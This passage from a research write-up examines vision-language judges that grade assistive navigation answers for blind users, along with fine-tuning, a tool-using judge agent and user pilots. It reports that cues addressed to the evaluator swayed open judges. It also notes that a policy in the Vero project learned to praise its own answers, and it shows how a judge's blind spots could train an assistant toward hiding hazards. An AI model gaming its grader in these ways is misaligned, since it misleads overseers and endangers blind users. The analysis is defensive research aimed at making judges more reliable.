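| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 34.6% | 59.9% | 34.8% | 16.9% |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 27.4% | 60.4% | 32.0% | 9.5% |
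| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.6% | 33.5% | 22.7% | 22.2% |

If the two sets of pairs are comparable, the cues misled all five open judges. Even the highest possible rate of choosing the faulty answer without a cue is well below the rate with one. The two closed judges chose the sound answer more often when the faulty one carried a cue, so they may have treated the cue as evidence of a fault.

Zhao and colleagues do not make clear what the judges compared with the answer containing the cue. They report how often judges chose the gold response in this test, which suggests that the gold response was the alternative. But they also write that they paired each answer containing a cue with its "unperturbed baseline", which could mean the same faulty answer without the cue. In that case, the before-and-after figures would not be comparable. The conclusion would still hold, because the open judges would have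 preferred the answer with the cue to an otherwise identical one, while the closed judges would have preferred the one without it.

A policy could learn such cues by accident. In the *Vero* project, a policy learned to praise its own answers, which is similar to some of these cues. Developers who use an open judge should therefore remove or penalise text addressed to the evaluator before scoring an answer.

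### Fine-tuning did not fix the judge

The VIABLE team tried to improve Qwen3-VL-8B with up to 10,000 examples from the benchmark. They first fine-tuned it on correct diagnoses, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. They tested it on a separate fifth of the benchmark.

On VisAssist, accuracy on single failures was 23.65% before fine-tuning, 23.90% after it and 23.46% after DPO. The judge named both of two failures in 2.75% of cases before fine-tuning, 2.15% after it and 2.07% after DPO. Changes on the other two collections were similarly small.

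Zhao and colleagues infer that a lack of labelled examples is probably not the main obstacle. But the experiment covers only one small model, and the largest training set gave the best results, so more data might still help. A different training method might also help, since GRPO reduced another small judge's errors in the study of perceptual judgment bias. That task was easier because the judge only had to rank the answers, not name the failure.

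### VIA-Judge-Agent

The team's other remedy, VIA-Judge-Agent, leaves the judge unchanged and gives it a procedure and extra tools. The judge first checks whether the text is repetitive or cut off. Software then detects and tracks objects in the video and estimates their distance and position. The judge uses these measurements to check for possible failures of perception, cognition and action, and gives each a confidence score. The system reports the two failures with the highest scores.

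Averaged across the three collections, weighted by number of samples, accuracy on single failures rose from 24.5% to 29.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 51.3% to 55.2% for GPT-5.4. The mean gain for the two models was 4.6 points. In a smaller test with Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 29.8% with the full system, 25.9% without the tools and 21.1% without the step-by-step procedure. Measurements therefore seem to be of little use to a judge without a procedure for applying them.

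The agent may have helped GPT-5.4 less than it appears. When two failures were planted in VIA-EgoDex answers, GPT-5.4 alone named both in 24.2% of cases on the full benchmark but only 16.8% on the one-fifth of it used to test the agent. With the agent, it reached 25.1%. The 7-point gap between GPT-5.4's two scores without the agent is too large to be chance with more than 10,000 samples, and the smaller set was apparently not harder, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored 5.2% on both. If the full-benchmark score is the better baseline, the agent added about 1 point on this measure instead of 8.

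#### Delay

The agent slowed a judge from about 13.5 seconds per sample to between 64 and 124 seconds, mostly because of the visual tools. The image-generation run described in the first section involved scoring 194,560 outputs. Scoring that many videos one at a time would take about 30 days without the agent and 144 to 279 days with it. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. The agent is therefore better suited to checking a subset of a training run's outputs than to scoring all of them.

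#### Better feedback, better answers?

The team also had a model rewrite its answers using the judge's feedback. Two researchers compared the rewritten answers with the originals, 100 for each collection. Rewrites based on the agent's feedback beat the originals more often than those based on the plain judge's feedback, by 27 percentage points on VisAssist, 15 on VIA-EgoDex and 3 on WAD. WAD covers outdoor walking, where a mistake is most likely to cause an injury, and a 3-point gain from 100 samples could easily be chance.

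Two blind or low-vision people then took part in a pilot study by voice call. Each heard 20 questions from VisAssist with two rewritten answers per question, without knowing which judge's feedback had guided each answer. They preferred the answer based on the agent's feedback in 27 of the 40 comparisons and the one based on the plain judge's feedback in 7, with 6 ties.

This is encouraging evidence that the answers were clearer and seemed more helpful. It can't show that they were more accurate, because the participants did not check them against the video and could have preferred a clear, confident answer that was wrong. The study was also too small to represent the range of people who use these assistants.

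### What such a judge could teach an assistant

VIABLE did not train an assistant on any judge's reward, so the harm from such training is inferred from the judges' errors and from what policies have learned in other settings. No one seems to have repeated this kind of test with newer judges, which may make fewer of these errors.

Omissions show how the harm could arise. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer, rejects 60% of answers that put a hazard in the wrong place, and rejects only 20% of answers that leave the hazard out. These numbers are invented. A policy that can locate a hazard correctly half the time then has two options:

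mention the hazard: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70

leave it out: 0.80

Training would favour silence, although most users would probably rather hear that something is ahead, even if its position is uncertain. A penalty for hedging, like the one in the on-device assistant's reward, would discourage these useful warnings.

A developer can test for this by planting omissions and location errors in the policy's own answers and comparing how often the judge rejects each. If the judge accepts omissions more often, the reward needs a separate check for hazards. An object detector could do part of that check if it can recognise curbs, steps and overhanging branches.

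The people who label these answers also need different roles. Sighted people can compare an answer with the video, and blind and low-vision people can say whether they could act on the answer. Kim and colleagues partly divided the work this way, with blind and low-vision people shaping the criteria and sighted people checking the scenes.

The best way to judge a navigation assistant is to observe what happens when people use it. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* describes early trials of Mobilio, an app that guides users with sensors and audio cues. The trials compared Mobilio with Google Maps, and participants used a cane in both cases. According to Azania (2026), in *Harvard smartphone app guides the blind faster, with fewer collisions*, people using Mobilio reached their destinations up to 13% faster and had 41% fewer indoor collisions.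 Such trials are too slow and risky to provide rewards during training, but a supervised trial on a safe course can show whether an assistant that scores well with a judge also helps people avoid obstacles.
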